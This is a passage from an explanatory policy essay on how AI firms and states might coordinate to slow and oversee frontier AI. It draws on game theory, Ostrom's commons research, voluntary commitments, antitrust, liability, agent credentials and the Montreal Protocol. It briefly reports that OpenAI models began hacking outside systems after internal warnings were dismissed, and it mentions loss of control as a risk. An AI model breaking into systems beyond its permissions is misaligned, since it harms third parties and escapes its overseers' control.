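The condition removes the risk of going first, because a firm that signs has to slow down only if enough others sign too. When exactly three others sign, a firm's signature brings the agreement into force and raises that firm's payoff by 1. But if all four others sign, the firm does better by staying out, so the most likely stable result is four members and one free rider. The firms may also fail to agree on which of them stays out, and then too few may sign.

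A threshold of five prevents free riding, since the agreement fails if any firm stays out, but it also lets any one firm block the agreement. If each firm has an independent 90% chance of signing, at least four will sign 92% of the time, but all five will sign only 59% of the time.

Economists call a binding version of this promise an assurance contract. Crowdfunding sites use one when they charge backers only if a project reaches its target. The site collects the money, so backers cannot enjoy the project and then refuse to pay. AI firms would need another way to enforce their agreement, because a firm that secretly returned to full speed in a five-firm agreement would gain 2. Each firm could leave a deposit with a third party and forfeit it for cheating, but the deposit would have to be worth more than 2, and somebody would have to detect the cheating.

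Since April 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, has allowed the company to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI promised to announce any such change and to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. The clause protects OpenAI from being the only careful firm, but if every developer had one, a single careless release could lead firms across the industry to loosen their safeguards.

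Firms need no contract for some practices once enough of them have started. When most hockey players wear helmets, wearing one no longer looks timid, so the remaining players may follow voluntarily. Schelling called the number needed to start this process a critical mass. Outside inspection might spread this way, because a developer that refused it after most rivals had accepted would seem to have something to hide. Slowing down is different because the last firm still racing may gain the most.

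### What makes shared rules last

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had managed pastures, fisheries and irrigation canals for generations, often without much help from the state. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she identified eight conditions that the lasting arrangements tended to share. Members knew who belonged, the rules suited local circumstances, and those who had to follow the rules could help to change them. Somebody watched for violations, penalties started small and grew with repeated or serious offences, and members had a cheap way to settle disputes. The state accepted their right to organise, and large systems were built from smaller ones.

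In the Swiss village of Törbel, for example, no family could send more cows to the shared summer pasture than it could feed through the winter. A local official fined those who sent too many and kept half of each fine. This gave the official a reason to look for violations, so the other villagers had grounds to trust that their neighbours were obeying.

These villagers would themselves have suffered if they had ruined the pasture. AI firms share part of the danger from advanced AI, but many of the harms from their work fall on people outside any agreement. Ostrom's conditions can therefore help predict whether a rule will last among AI firms, but not whether the firms will choose a rule that protects everyone else.

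### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies made the best-known earlier promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. Each agreed to publish a framework stating what level of risk it would consider intolerable and how it would stay below that level. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below that level. The frameworks were due by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

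By the end of 2025, 12 of the 20 companies had published one, according to METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also counted 12 companies that had published or updated such frameworks during 2025. Counting how many companies followed their frameworks is much harder, partly because each company chose its own thresholds.

In August 2025, *Time* reported that 60 British parliamentarians had accused Google of breaking the commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro before publishing details of the model's safety tests. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments. Nobody had the authority to settle the dispute, and the commitments contained no penalty for breaking them.

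### A request from employees

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to pace automated AI research. Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance, without halting development. The employees wanted society to have the option of slowing down to allow time for security measures and better oversight, but they did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

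They gave two reasons why no company could do this alone. Each company and country faces strong competitive pressure not to slow down by itself, and the world lacks tools for slowing all frontier AI development together. The first reason could describe either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. The second matters in both cases, because firms cannot rely on an agreement that nobody can check.

The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because the statement would help create common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. In a stag hunt, common knowledge could persuade firms that their rivals would also hold back. Schulman also wanted companies to start designing coordination mechanisms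 before the government became involved. Shengjia Zhao of Meta thought that only an international effort would work, and that a bad one could make things worse.

### Amodei's three steps

In September 2026, Amodei proposed a three-step plan for pacing AI progress. In the first step, each frontier company admits embedded evaluators. In the second, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. In the third, democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, including China. The steps need not happen strictly in that order.

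Amodei thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling powerful agents. He believes current models are capable enough, and that even one or two extra years of research on them would greatly reduce the risk. An agreement to slow down would therefore add little safety if firms merely released the same models later, without using the time for this research.

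Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for other firms. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), the evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops. Sam Altman called the proposal a "great idea" and committed OpenAI to it too. The evaluators are supposed to check whether a company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and assess both how it trains models and the finished products.

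Giving evaluators access inside a company could make a later agreement to slow down easier to keep. An evaluator there might notice within weeks that the company had resumed a paused project, while rivals could easily miss it. In the example of repeated dealings, the agreement's survival depended on noticing violations early.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that the evaluators would remain independent. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, but Karpf points out that banks accept these supervisors because the government requires them to. He expects evaluators without government backing to resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at its client Enron. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators sit beside its staff, have the same skills and earn a fifth as much, Karpf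 expects them eventually to apply for jobs there. The money to match Anthropic's salaries might come from funders who are invested in the company.

Törbel is evidence that monitoring doesn't always need the state's backing. But its official answered to the other villagers, whereas Anthropic made its commitment alone and can withdraw it. Karpf quotes a critic, SE Gyges, who makes the same complaint about METR, the group Amodei named as a possible evaluator. Developers could reduce the problem by paying into a common fund that chose evaluators for all of them, and by barring evaluators from taking jobs at companies they had inspected. But they would have to show their most valuable secrets to people chosen partly by their competitors. Amodei wants governments to require other frontier companies to match Anthropic's commitment, so he and Karpf disagree more about the value of starting voluntarily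 than about the need for law.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, and that day he ordered federal agencies to use it. The executives were Amodei of Anthropic, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Elon Musk of xAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia.

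webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes much of the text, which calls for "four layers of controls and audits" at each company:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems.
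2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and ensures that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update standards, and acknowledged that it may eventually make sense to turn the steps into law. The accord sets no deadline, and Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called the accord morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves.

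The signatories disagreed about how much the accord had settled. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Zuckerberg had opposed a coordinated slowdown two weeks earlier, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). He could still sign because none of the accord's four layers requires a company to slow down. The accord probably won wider support by leaving out a slowdown, which was the most contested question.

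Compared with Ostrom's conditions, the accord has several gaps:

| Ostrom's condition | The accord |
|---|---|
| Clear membership | Six named companies, but no rule for newcomers or departures |
| Rules that suit the members | The same four layers for all, including a company that mainly sells chips |
| Members can change the rules | Yes, through regular meetings |
| Monitoring | An outside auditor for each company, but none for the group |
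| Graduated penalties | None |
| A way to settle disputes | None |
| The state accepts the right to organise | The president signed, but gave no protection from competition law |
| Smaller units within larger ones | Several layers inside each company, none above it |

The accord's main weakness is its lack of shared monitoring. Auditors report to a committee of the audited company's own board, so rivals learn little about whether that company is keeping its word and have no more reason to hold back than they did before the accord. A company could reassure rivals by publishing its auditor's findings, but the accord does not require this.

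Internal checks also depend on managers who listen to warnings. Basu reports that on the day of the signing, the *New York Times* revealed that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems. An independent board committee is a sensible response, but it would help only if directors were willing to overrule executives when a delay cost the company money.

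The agreement could still work without formal penalties. Public embarrassment can hurt a company that wants to sell shares, and the signatories could add penalties later at their regular meetings. But many of the communities Ostrom studied refined their rules over generations. The signatories may have only a few years to refine theirs if their own forecasts about automated research are right.

### Competition law

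An agreement that slowed development would face a legal obstacle in the United States. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts automatically condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, and judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing their harm to competition against their benefits to it.

On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company. They argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint relies on public statements and news reports, with no leaked documents. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance.

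Amodei wrote that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver" for some safety conversations. Altman answered that OpenAI did not need to wait for one. OpenAI's policy chief then confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs cite the waiver request as evidence that the companies knew the risk, and the decision to go ahead as evidence of intent.

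The suit shows a problem with conditional commitments. They work best when each firm announces publicly and precisely what it will do if others do the same, but such an announcement also looks like an invitation to agree. Some opponents of the AI race want a firm to simply pause and hope others follow. That firm would face less legal risk but would have less assurance that any others would pause.

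The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself. They argue that the law forbids companies to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability" (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Their position would leave each firm to restrain itself, but the employees argue in *Pacing the Frontier* that competition prevents this. The plaintiffs accept that companies may ask the government for regulation or an exemption.

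An exemption has little political support. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption. In business, a moat is a barrier that protects a company from competitors. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

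Their suspicion has some basis. In the five-firm example, slowing down made everyone safer, but an agreement to slow down could also spare the five companies the cost of competing and help them keep newcomers out. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts whether AI firms that coordinate for safety need special protection. One expert quoted there noted that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Most of the panel opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance from antitrust agencies. A company can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a plan.

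Such a letter would help most with agreements that resemble ordinary technical standards. Common tests, shared incident reports and outside evaluators could be lawful even if they delayed some releases. Altman seems to have this kind of pacing in mind, since he expects monitoring and safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough) to slow progress because they are costly. A direct limit on how fast rivals may improve their models is much harder to defend. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding was justified because such bidding might lead to unsafe buildings. The Court held that the rule of reason does not allow a defence based on the idea that competition itself is harmful.

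A judge applying the rule of reason looks mainly for effects on competition, while the chief benefit of a slowdown would be greater public safety. One of the Chamber's experts thought that agencies were neither entitled nor qualified to weigh competition against safety. If so, a legislature is better placed to set the pace, and firms that obey a law do not need an agreement with one another.

### A few signatories and many deployers

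Even a lawful, well-enforced agreement would bind only its members. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the accord, and neither did any Chinese developer. Suppose the signatories agreed to delay a dangerous ability by a year, but an outsider was six months behind them. The outsider would reach it first, and the delay would be six months instead of twelve.

An agreement among the few developers that produce the most capable models could still be worthwhile. It could delay the first appearance of a new ability, and might also delay followers who copy the leaders. Members could warn each other about flaws and use the extra time to repair systems before open-weight models caught up.

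Developers could also influence deployers more by changing their default settings together. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all made their agents ask for human approval before high-stakes decisions, a customer who disliked this could not avoid it by switching among the three. Customers could still switch to open-weight models, however, and an agreement among suppliers to impose the same terms on customers might break competition law.

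The accord covers deployment, but for a limited purpose. Its first layer requires companies to watch for models that help with attacks or break into other systems. This monitoring would not flag a bank whose agent wrongly refuses honest companies, or a thousand firms that each dismissed a few reviewers.

Banks could make their own agreement. They already meet several of Ostrom's conditions, since each needs a licence and supervisors inspect them regularly. They could promise to keep people reviewing refusals, and let an outside body plant errors in their files to check whether the reviewers notice them. But they would have to win over newcomers that compete on price, and an agreement to keep costly staff could lead to an antitrust suit. The banks would also choose the level of review that suited them, which in the earlier example of ten banks was far below the level best for society.

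## Laws and technical systems that bind every deployer

A state can bind firms that would never sign an agreement. In the prisoner's dilemma between two banks, each gained 1 by delegating, so a fine of more than 1 would lead both to hold back if the state caught every breach. The fine must exceed 5 if the state catches one breach in five, and 100 if it catches one in a hundred, which may be more than a bank can pay. A law's effect therefore depends on which firms it covers and how officials find breaches, as well as on the penalty.

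### Rules for developers

In November 2026, Amodei proposed five principles for an American law on AI. His case for legislation is that a single company could endanger everyone by breaking ranks, however careful the others were (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and to disclose serious incidents. Government agencies, or testers they license, would check models for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. The government could block a model's training, internal use or release through a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary decisions. Companies would also have to admit embedded evaluators, as Anthropic did voluntarily. A "speed limit" would restrict how quickly AI can improve AI.

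The last principle concerns the pace of the whole industry. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes it as a set of capability thresholds that would stop developers from training or deploying models without matching gains in safety and security. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report that OpenAI's founders proposed something similar on the same day.

Several of these duties would apply inside a developer's own data centre, where rules about how banks use agents have no effect. The speed limit is the newest of them. For 60 to 90 days after finishing a much more capable model, a developer could not use it to help build the next one. Suppose that serious work on each model starts only when the previous one may help. The number of models a developer could build in a year would then be:

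| Time needed to build a model | No wait | 14-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 2 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| One week | 52 | 17 | 3.8 |

The wait has a modest effect while research is slow, but a very large one if automation speeds research up. It would therefore burden developers least now, before they can automate most of their research.

Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days for itself, during which it can still use the new model for safety and security work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the shorter wait to pressure from investors and competitors. If so, a law could impose a longer wait that the company would not adopt alone, because its American rivals would have to wait too.

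Embedded evaluators could look for breaches in the records of a developer's computers, but the law would need clear definitions. A developer might make ten small improvements in a row, none large enough to trigger the wait. Safety research can also make a model more capable, since a model that follows instructions more reliably is usually more useful.

California already has a narrower law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026. The governor had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), SB 53's main duties require the most advanced developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, report critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers. CalMatters reports that they must also send the state confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal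 use of models.

Nobody had the authority to decide whether Google had kept its Seoul commitments. California's Attorney General can sue a large developer that breaks its published framework, but the developer writes that framework and can revise it, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* notes that legislators also dropped compulsory outside audits. The state will therefore learn of most breaches only from the company, its employees or members of the public.

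Congress had passed no comparable law by early December 2026. Democrats will control both houses from January, but Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton he expected the Trump administration to veto AI regulation. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house. Amodei wants any federal law to leave states free to go further, so that a weak national law could not cancel a stronger one in California.

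### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when regulation serves the industry it is supposed to restrain. David Sacks, who advises President Trump, considers Amodei's plan an obvious example. He argues that large laboratories can afford the fixed costs of compliance but start-ups cannot. A compliance cost of $20 million a year would be 0.1% of revenue for a company that earned $20 billion and 40% for one that earned $50 million.

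Which developers an AI law binds depends on its threshold. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that Sacks objected in October to a draft bill covering models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. If an H100 chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a training run of that size takes about 7 million chip-hours and costs $14 million at $2 an hour, which a well-funded start-up could pay. Sacks therefore has a good argument against that threshold, but a weaker one against Amodei's November outline, which Parekh says would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. California's threshold is ten times the draft bill's, and the state reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

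VandeHei and Allen point out, however, that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models that people can download and alter. A law that exempted every start-up could miss some of these models.

Another version of the charge concerns who writes the rules. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, supports regulation but opposes leaving it to Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic has promised to back its policy proposals with substantial money, so legislators have reason to examine them closely. But the industry is divided over such rules. Anthropic supported California's SB 53, while two technology trade groups opposed it, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Legislators could therefore hear from companies on both sides before setting the threshold themselves.

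### Rules for deployers

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, also places duties on deployers. It lists "high-risk" uses of AI, such as deciding who gets a job, a loan or a university place. The supplier of a high-risk system must design it so that people can understand its limits, override its results and stop it. The deployer must assign people with the training, authority and support to oversee the system. It must also monitor the system and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. Fines for deployers can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

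Authorities can demand the logs, and anyone seriously affected by a high-risk decision can ask the deployer to explain it. But our bank's account-opening agent would probably fall outside these rules. The list of high-risk uses covers AI that judges whether individuals are creditworthy, with an exception for detecting financial fraud, but does not mention checks on companies that want an account. All the banks in a country might therefore be able to refuse the same honest companies without breaking the Act.

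Even where the duties apply, an inspector can more easily confirm that a reviewer exists than that the review works. In Anthropic's coding study, people let most of the dangerous commands through. The Act requires suppliers to help reviewers stay aware that they may rely too much on a system, but awareness alone may not make them read more carefully. To find out whether the review works, an authority would have to test the reviewers as well as read the bank's description of their jobs.

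These duties have not yet begun. Those for the listed uses were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, will start on 2 August 2028. The European Commission had argued that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. If AI prices keep falling at the 47% a quarter that Stewart reported, a given task will become about 97% cheaper during the 16-month delay for the listed uses. Firms may therefore reorganise around agents before the rules on human oversight take effect.

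### Liability and insurance

A state can make firms pay for the harm their agents cause, instead of telling them which precautions to take. Suppose a firm's agent has a 1% chance each year of doing $100 million of damage to other people, and a precaution costing $300,000 a year would halve that chance.

| Situation | Yearly saving to the firm in expected damages | Is the precaution worthwhile for the firm? |
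|---|---|---|
| The firm pays for all the damage | $500,000 | Yes |
| Victims can identify the firm half the time | $250,000 | No |
| The firm has only $20 million | $100,000 | No |

Courts could correct for the difficulty of identifying firms by doubling the damages, but they cannot collect money a firm does not have.

Amodei wants AI companies that fail to take reasonable care to pay in proportion to their fault, even if they complied with every AI law. He also thinks liability is not enough without regulation. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees on both points in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. A fault-based rule can be hard on victims, who must establish what reasonable care required while the developer, seller and deployer blame one another. Under strict liability, victims need not prove fault. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies this rule to defective software,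 including AI. It covers injuries and certain losses to individuals, so it would not help a company that a bank's agent wrongly refused.

Liability also requires a victim whose loss a court can measure. A customer who loses money because of an agent's mistake has such a loss, but nobody can sue a bank because dismissing one more reviewer left the country slightly less able to run its banks without AI.

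Compulsory insurance would help when firms have too little money to pay for the harm they cause. An insurer could inspect a bank's agents and charge more if the bank was careless, so the bank would pay for some of its risk every year, not only after an accident. But insurers need losses that do not all happen at once. If 1,000 banks each have an independent 1% chance of a claim each year, an insurer can expect about ten claims a year. If the banks all use the same model and it fails everywhere once a century, the average is still ten claims a year, but all 1,000 come in the same year.

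The largest risks may be uninsurable. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites Anthropic's share prospectus, in which the company warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover an AI catastrophe. American nuclear law offers a partial model. When an accident costs more than one operator's insurance covers, the other reactor operators must contribute up to a limit, which gives them a reason to care about one another's safety. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts add punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have become catastrophes, so that a firm pays for part of an uninsurable risk while it still has money.

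### Taxes on automation

In the layoff model, a tax on each automated task reduced automation to the level that was best for all the firms. Governments have mostly considered cruder measures. South Korea reduced a tax deduction for investment in automation in 2017, and the American senator Bernie Sanders called for a "robot tax" on large companies in 2025. Existing taxes often encourage automation. In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020), Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated that the United States taxed labour at 25.5% to 33.5%, but software and equipment at about 5% after a 2017 reform. Narrowing that gap would make agents less attractive without requiring officials to count automated tasks.

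A tax on tokens would be easy to collect, because developers and cloud companies already measure them to bill customers. But it would have little effect at ordinary rates. If a bank's agent writes 100,000 tokens to process an application, at $4 per million, the bank pays $0.40. A 10% tax adds four cents. A reviewer who spends ten minutes on the same application at $60 an hour costs $10, so the bank would still dismiss the reviewer. A tax large enough to change that decision would also fall on harmless uses, and would encourage firms to run open-weight models on their own chips, where no outside company measures the tokens.

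### Asking a court to stop development

A court can act without waiting for a legislature. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and three other non-profits asked a San Francisco judge to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new models, as Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. They call recursive self-improvement and developing AGI unlawful, among other practices, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). No defendant had filed a response by the next day.

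The groups are using California's Unfair Competition Law, under which private plaintiffs can ask a court to stop business practices that break other laws. They allege that the companies endanger public health and interfere with other people's computer systems. A plaintiff must also have lost money or property. The groups say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the dangers of AI, and California's Supreme Court accepted a similar loss in a 2023 case.

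A court order could stop all five companies before a disaster, whereas damages are awarded only afterwards. It would not stop Chinese developers or people running existing models. The judge would also have to decide what counted as a new model, and then check compliance without a specialist agency.

Much of the plaintiffs' evidence consists of warnings by the companies' leaders, including Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". If such statements help the plaintiffs win, executives will have a reason to make fewer. Four of the five companies also face the antitrust suit over an alleged agreement to slow down. Separate courts might give conflicting answers about how much the companies should slow down and whether they may do it together, but a legislature could decide both in one law.

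### Identifying agents

Officials cannot impose fines, and victims cannot collect damages, unless they know whose agent caused the harm. Hugging Face did not know this when it disclosed the July break-in. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), Alan Chan and colleagues propose shared technical systems, outside the agents, that would attribute agents' actions to people or companies, shape how agents interact, and detect and remedy harm. They compare these systems to HTTPS, the protocol that lets a browser check that it has reached a bank's real website.

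An agent identifier could work in much the same way. A registry would verify a company's identity and issue its agent a digital credential that names the company and states what the agent may do. The agent would sign its messages with a secret key. Anyone could then use the matching public key to confirm that the credential holder sent a message and that nobody had changed it.

Who can run such a system depends on where the agents interact. The Australian government commissioned *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) but has not adopted it as policy. The paper distinguishes three settings. Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent and can change the whole system. Under federated governance, several organisations bring their agents into a shared environment with agreed rules, so none can change the whole system alone. In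 open environments, agents use public infrastructure with no central authority.

Suppose a small trading company's agent is trying to buy 5,000 boxes at $2 each. It finds a sales agent on the open internet that claims to represent a packaging firm. They agree on the price, and the buying agent sends $10,000 to the account in the seller's message. No boxes arrive, and the packaging firm says it has never used a sales agent. The trading company has its own agent's messages, but they do not show whether an impostor took the money or the packaging firm is lying. Its bank can trace the payment, but the recipient has already moved the money.

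Now suppose both firms belong to a marketplace with federated governance. The buying agent first checks the sales agent's credential, which names the packaging firm and permits sales of up to $20,000. An impostor without the firm's secret key would fail this check. The marketplace requires a person to confirm orders above $5,000, so an employee of the trading company sees the price and supplier before the agent pays. The marketplace holds the money until delivery and keeps a record of both agents' offers that neither firm can alter. If only 3,000 boxes arrive, the marketplace uses the record to confirm what the packaging firm promised and returns $4,000. It can suspend the credential if the firm keeps delivering too little.

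These safeguards address two problems that *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) borrows from economics. A person who delegates a task may not know important facts about whoever performs it, or may be unable to see what they do. A credential helps with the first problem and an activity record with the second. But neither would reveal that the buying agent could have found cheaper boxes. If all the sales agents ran on the same model and raised their prices together, customers could pay too much even with valid credentials and complete records.

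### Agents outside the system

Anyone with suitable hardware can run an open-weight model without a credential or an activity record. People planning crimes have the most reason to do this, because credentials and records would make them easier to find.

One reply is that agents can do little business alone. They need banks to make payments and platforms to reach customers, and running them in large numbers usually requires a cloud company's chips. If these providers accepted only agents with credentials, most honest firms would join the credential scheme. Suppose joining costs a firm $20,000 a year and its agents earn it $500,000 a year in profit from dealing with others. Joining is worthwhile once partners who account for more than 4% of that profit require it. A state could start this process by requiring banks, which it already licenses, to accept only agents with credentials.

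Email provides a precedent. In February 2024, Google began requiring anyone who sends more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail users to authenticate those messages, and it later reported a 65% fall in unauthenticated messages. Spammers can authenticate their messages too, but this identifies them, so Google can block them.

How well such requirements would work for agents depends on what an actor wants to do:

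| Activity | What it requires from others | Likely effect of the requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Opening bank accounts with agents | A banking licence | Strong, because supervisors can inspect the bank |
| Trading through agents | Payment services and trading partners | Fairly strong, but agents could use a person's account or cryptocurrency |
| Running 10,000 agents | One to a few dozen racks of chips | Partial, because some actors own enough chips |
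| Breaking into a poorly protected network | An internet connection and one capable agent | Weak |

An agent that uses a website the way a person does could also pretend to be a person. To prevent this, a platform would have to ask people to prove that they are human, which could reduce their privacy somewhat and exclude those without the right documents.

Cloud companies could check their customers' identities, as banks do. The US Commerce Department proposed such a rule for foreign customers in January 2024. But a cloud company that knows who rents its chips may still not know what the agents on them are doing, and many customers pay for assurance that nobody will inspect what they run.

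The requirements would also give banks, platforms and cloud companies power over everyone who depends on them. A government could order them to shut out a firm it disliked, and a large platform could write the membership rules to exclude competitors. Published conditions and a right of appeal to an independent body would limit such abuse, but an honest firm that was wrongly rejected would still have fewer alternatives.

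The system offers the least protection against intruders, who don't need permission from the network they attack. Attempts are cheap, and a criminal could pay for many through someone else's account or run the model on private hardware. Bank and cloud records may help investigators afterwards, if the criminal used providers that keep such records and are in a country that will share them.

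## Agreements between states

A law can bind every firm in a country, but firms abroad can carry on. A state that makes its developers slow down may therefore lose ground to one that does not, just as a bank that holds back from delegating to AI may lose ground to a rival that delegates. In September 2026, President Trump gave this reason for rejecting a slowdown, telling reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to TechRadar's *Pacing the Frontier*. His Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had already said the "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead, as Seth reported in *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (2026).

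A state acting alone can restrain deployers more easily when they serve its own residents than when they export. If it requires human review of decisions to refuse bank accounts, every bank serving its residents must comply, so domestic banks lose little business to foreign ones. Exporters lack this protection because their foreign competitors may not face the same rule. If compulsory review costs a software exporter 3% of its revenue and its profit margin is 5%, it loses more than half its profit on foreign sales. National rules also can't stop an attack from abroad.

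### How the Montreal Protocol rewarded joining

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which ended most production of CFCs, the chemicals that thin the ozone layer, overcame a similar problem. It first required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Its members later agreed to stop using them altogether, and by 2009 every country in the United Nations had joined.

Each country could have benefited from other countries' cuts in CFCs without making its own. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the economist Scott Barrett explained why countries joined the Montreal Protocol anyway. Members could not trade CFCs with non-members and had to restrict imports of non-members' products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. From 1990, rich members also paid poorer members' extra costs of complying.

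Suppose that there are ten countries. As in the example of the ten banks, giving up CFCs costs a country 3 and benefits every country, including itself, by 1. Without a trade rule, a country that joins is always 2 worse off. Now suppose that trade in these goods between any two countries is worth 0.5 to each, and that members stop this trade with non-members. A country that stays out loses 0.5 for every member, and one that joins loses 0.5 for every country still outside. If *k* of the other nine have joined, the advantage of joining is

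0.5*k* − 0.5(9 − *k*) − 2 = *k* − 6.5

A payment of 2 towards a poorer country's costs raises this to *k* − 4.5.

| Other countries that have joined | Advantage of joining, no trade rule | With the trade rule | With the trade rule and a payment of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | −6.5 | −4.5 |
| 5 | −2 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| 7 | −2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 9 | −2 | 2.5 | 4.5 |

With the trade rule, a country does better by joining once seven others have joined. The payment lowers that number to five. But joining first is now even worse, so the treaty was also a conditional commitment, taking effect only after ratification by at least 11 countries together accounting for two-thirds of the world's CFC consumption.

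The payments can benefit the countries that make them. If seven rich countries in the example pay three poor ones to join, each rich country spends about 0.9 and gains 3. China joined the Protocol in 1991 and India in 1992, after rich members had agreed to pay.

Countries must also believe that members would really stop the trade. Barrett argues that members had good reason to, because factories could otherwise have moved to non-members and exported CFCs back, which would have undone the cuts and hurt the members' producers.

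The Montreal Protocol had an advantage because the United States, the largest user of CFCs, had a reason to cut them whatever other countries did. Barrett cites an American government estimate that cutting CFCs would cost the country $21 billion and bring it benefits of more than $1.3 trillion, even if no other country acted. The Trump administration, by contrast, believes that a unilateral slowdown in AI would harm the United States.

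### What AI shares with CFCs

The supply of advanced AI chips is at least as concentrated as the supply of CFCs was. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. A group of countries including Taiwan, the Netherlands and the United States could refuse chips to any country that stayed outside an agreement.

But an outsider could still download an open-weight model or copy a closed one through distillation. Suppose this reduces the outsider's trade loss from 0.5 to 0.2 for each member. In the example, a country that receives no payment then does better by staying out, even if all nine others have joined.

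AI also has military value, so a country that limits its AI may fear becoming easier to defeat, which was not a risk when countries changed their refrigerants. It could regard being the only one to hold back as far worse than any loss of trade.

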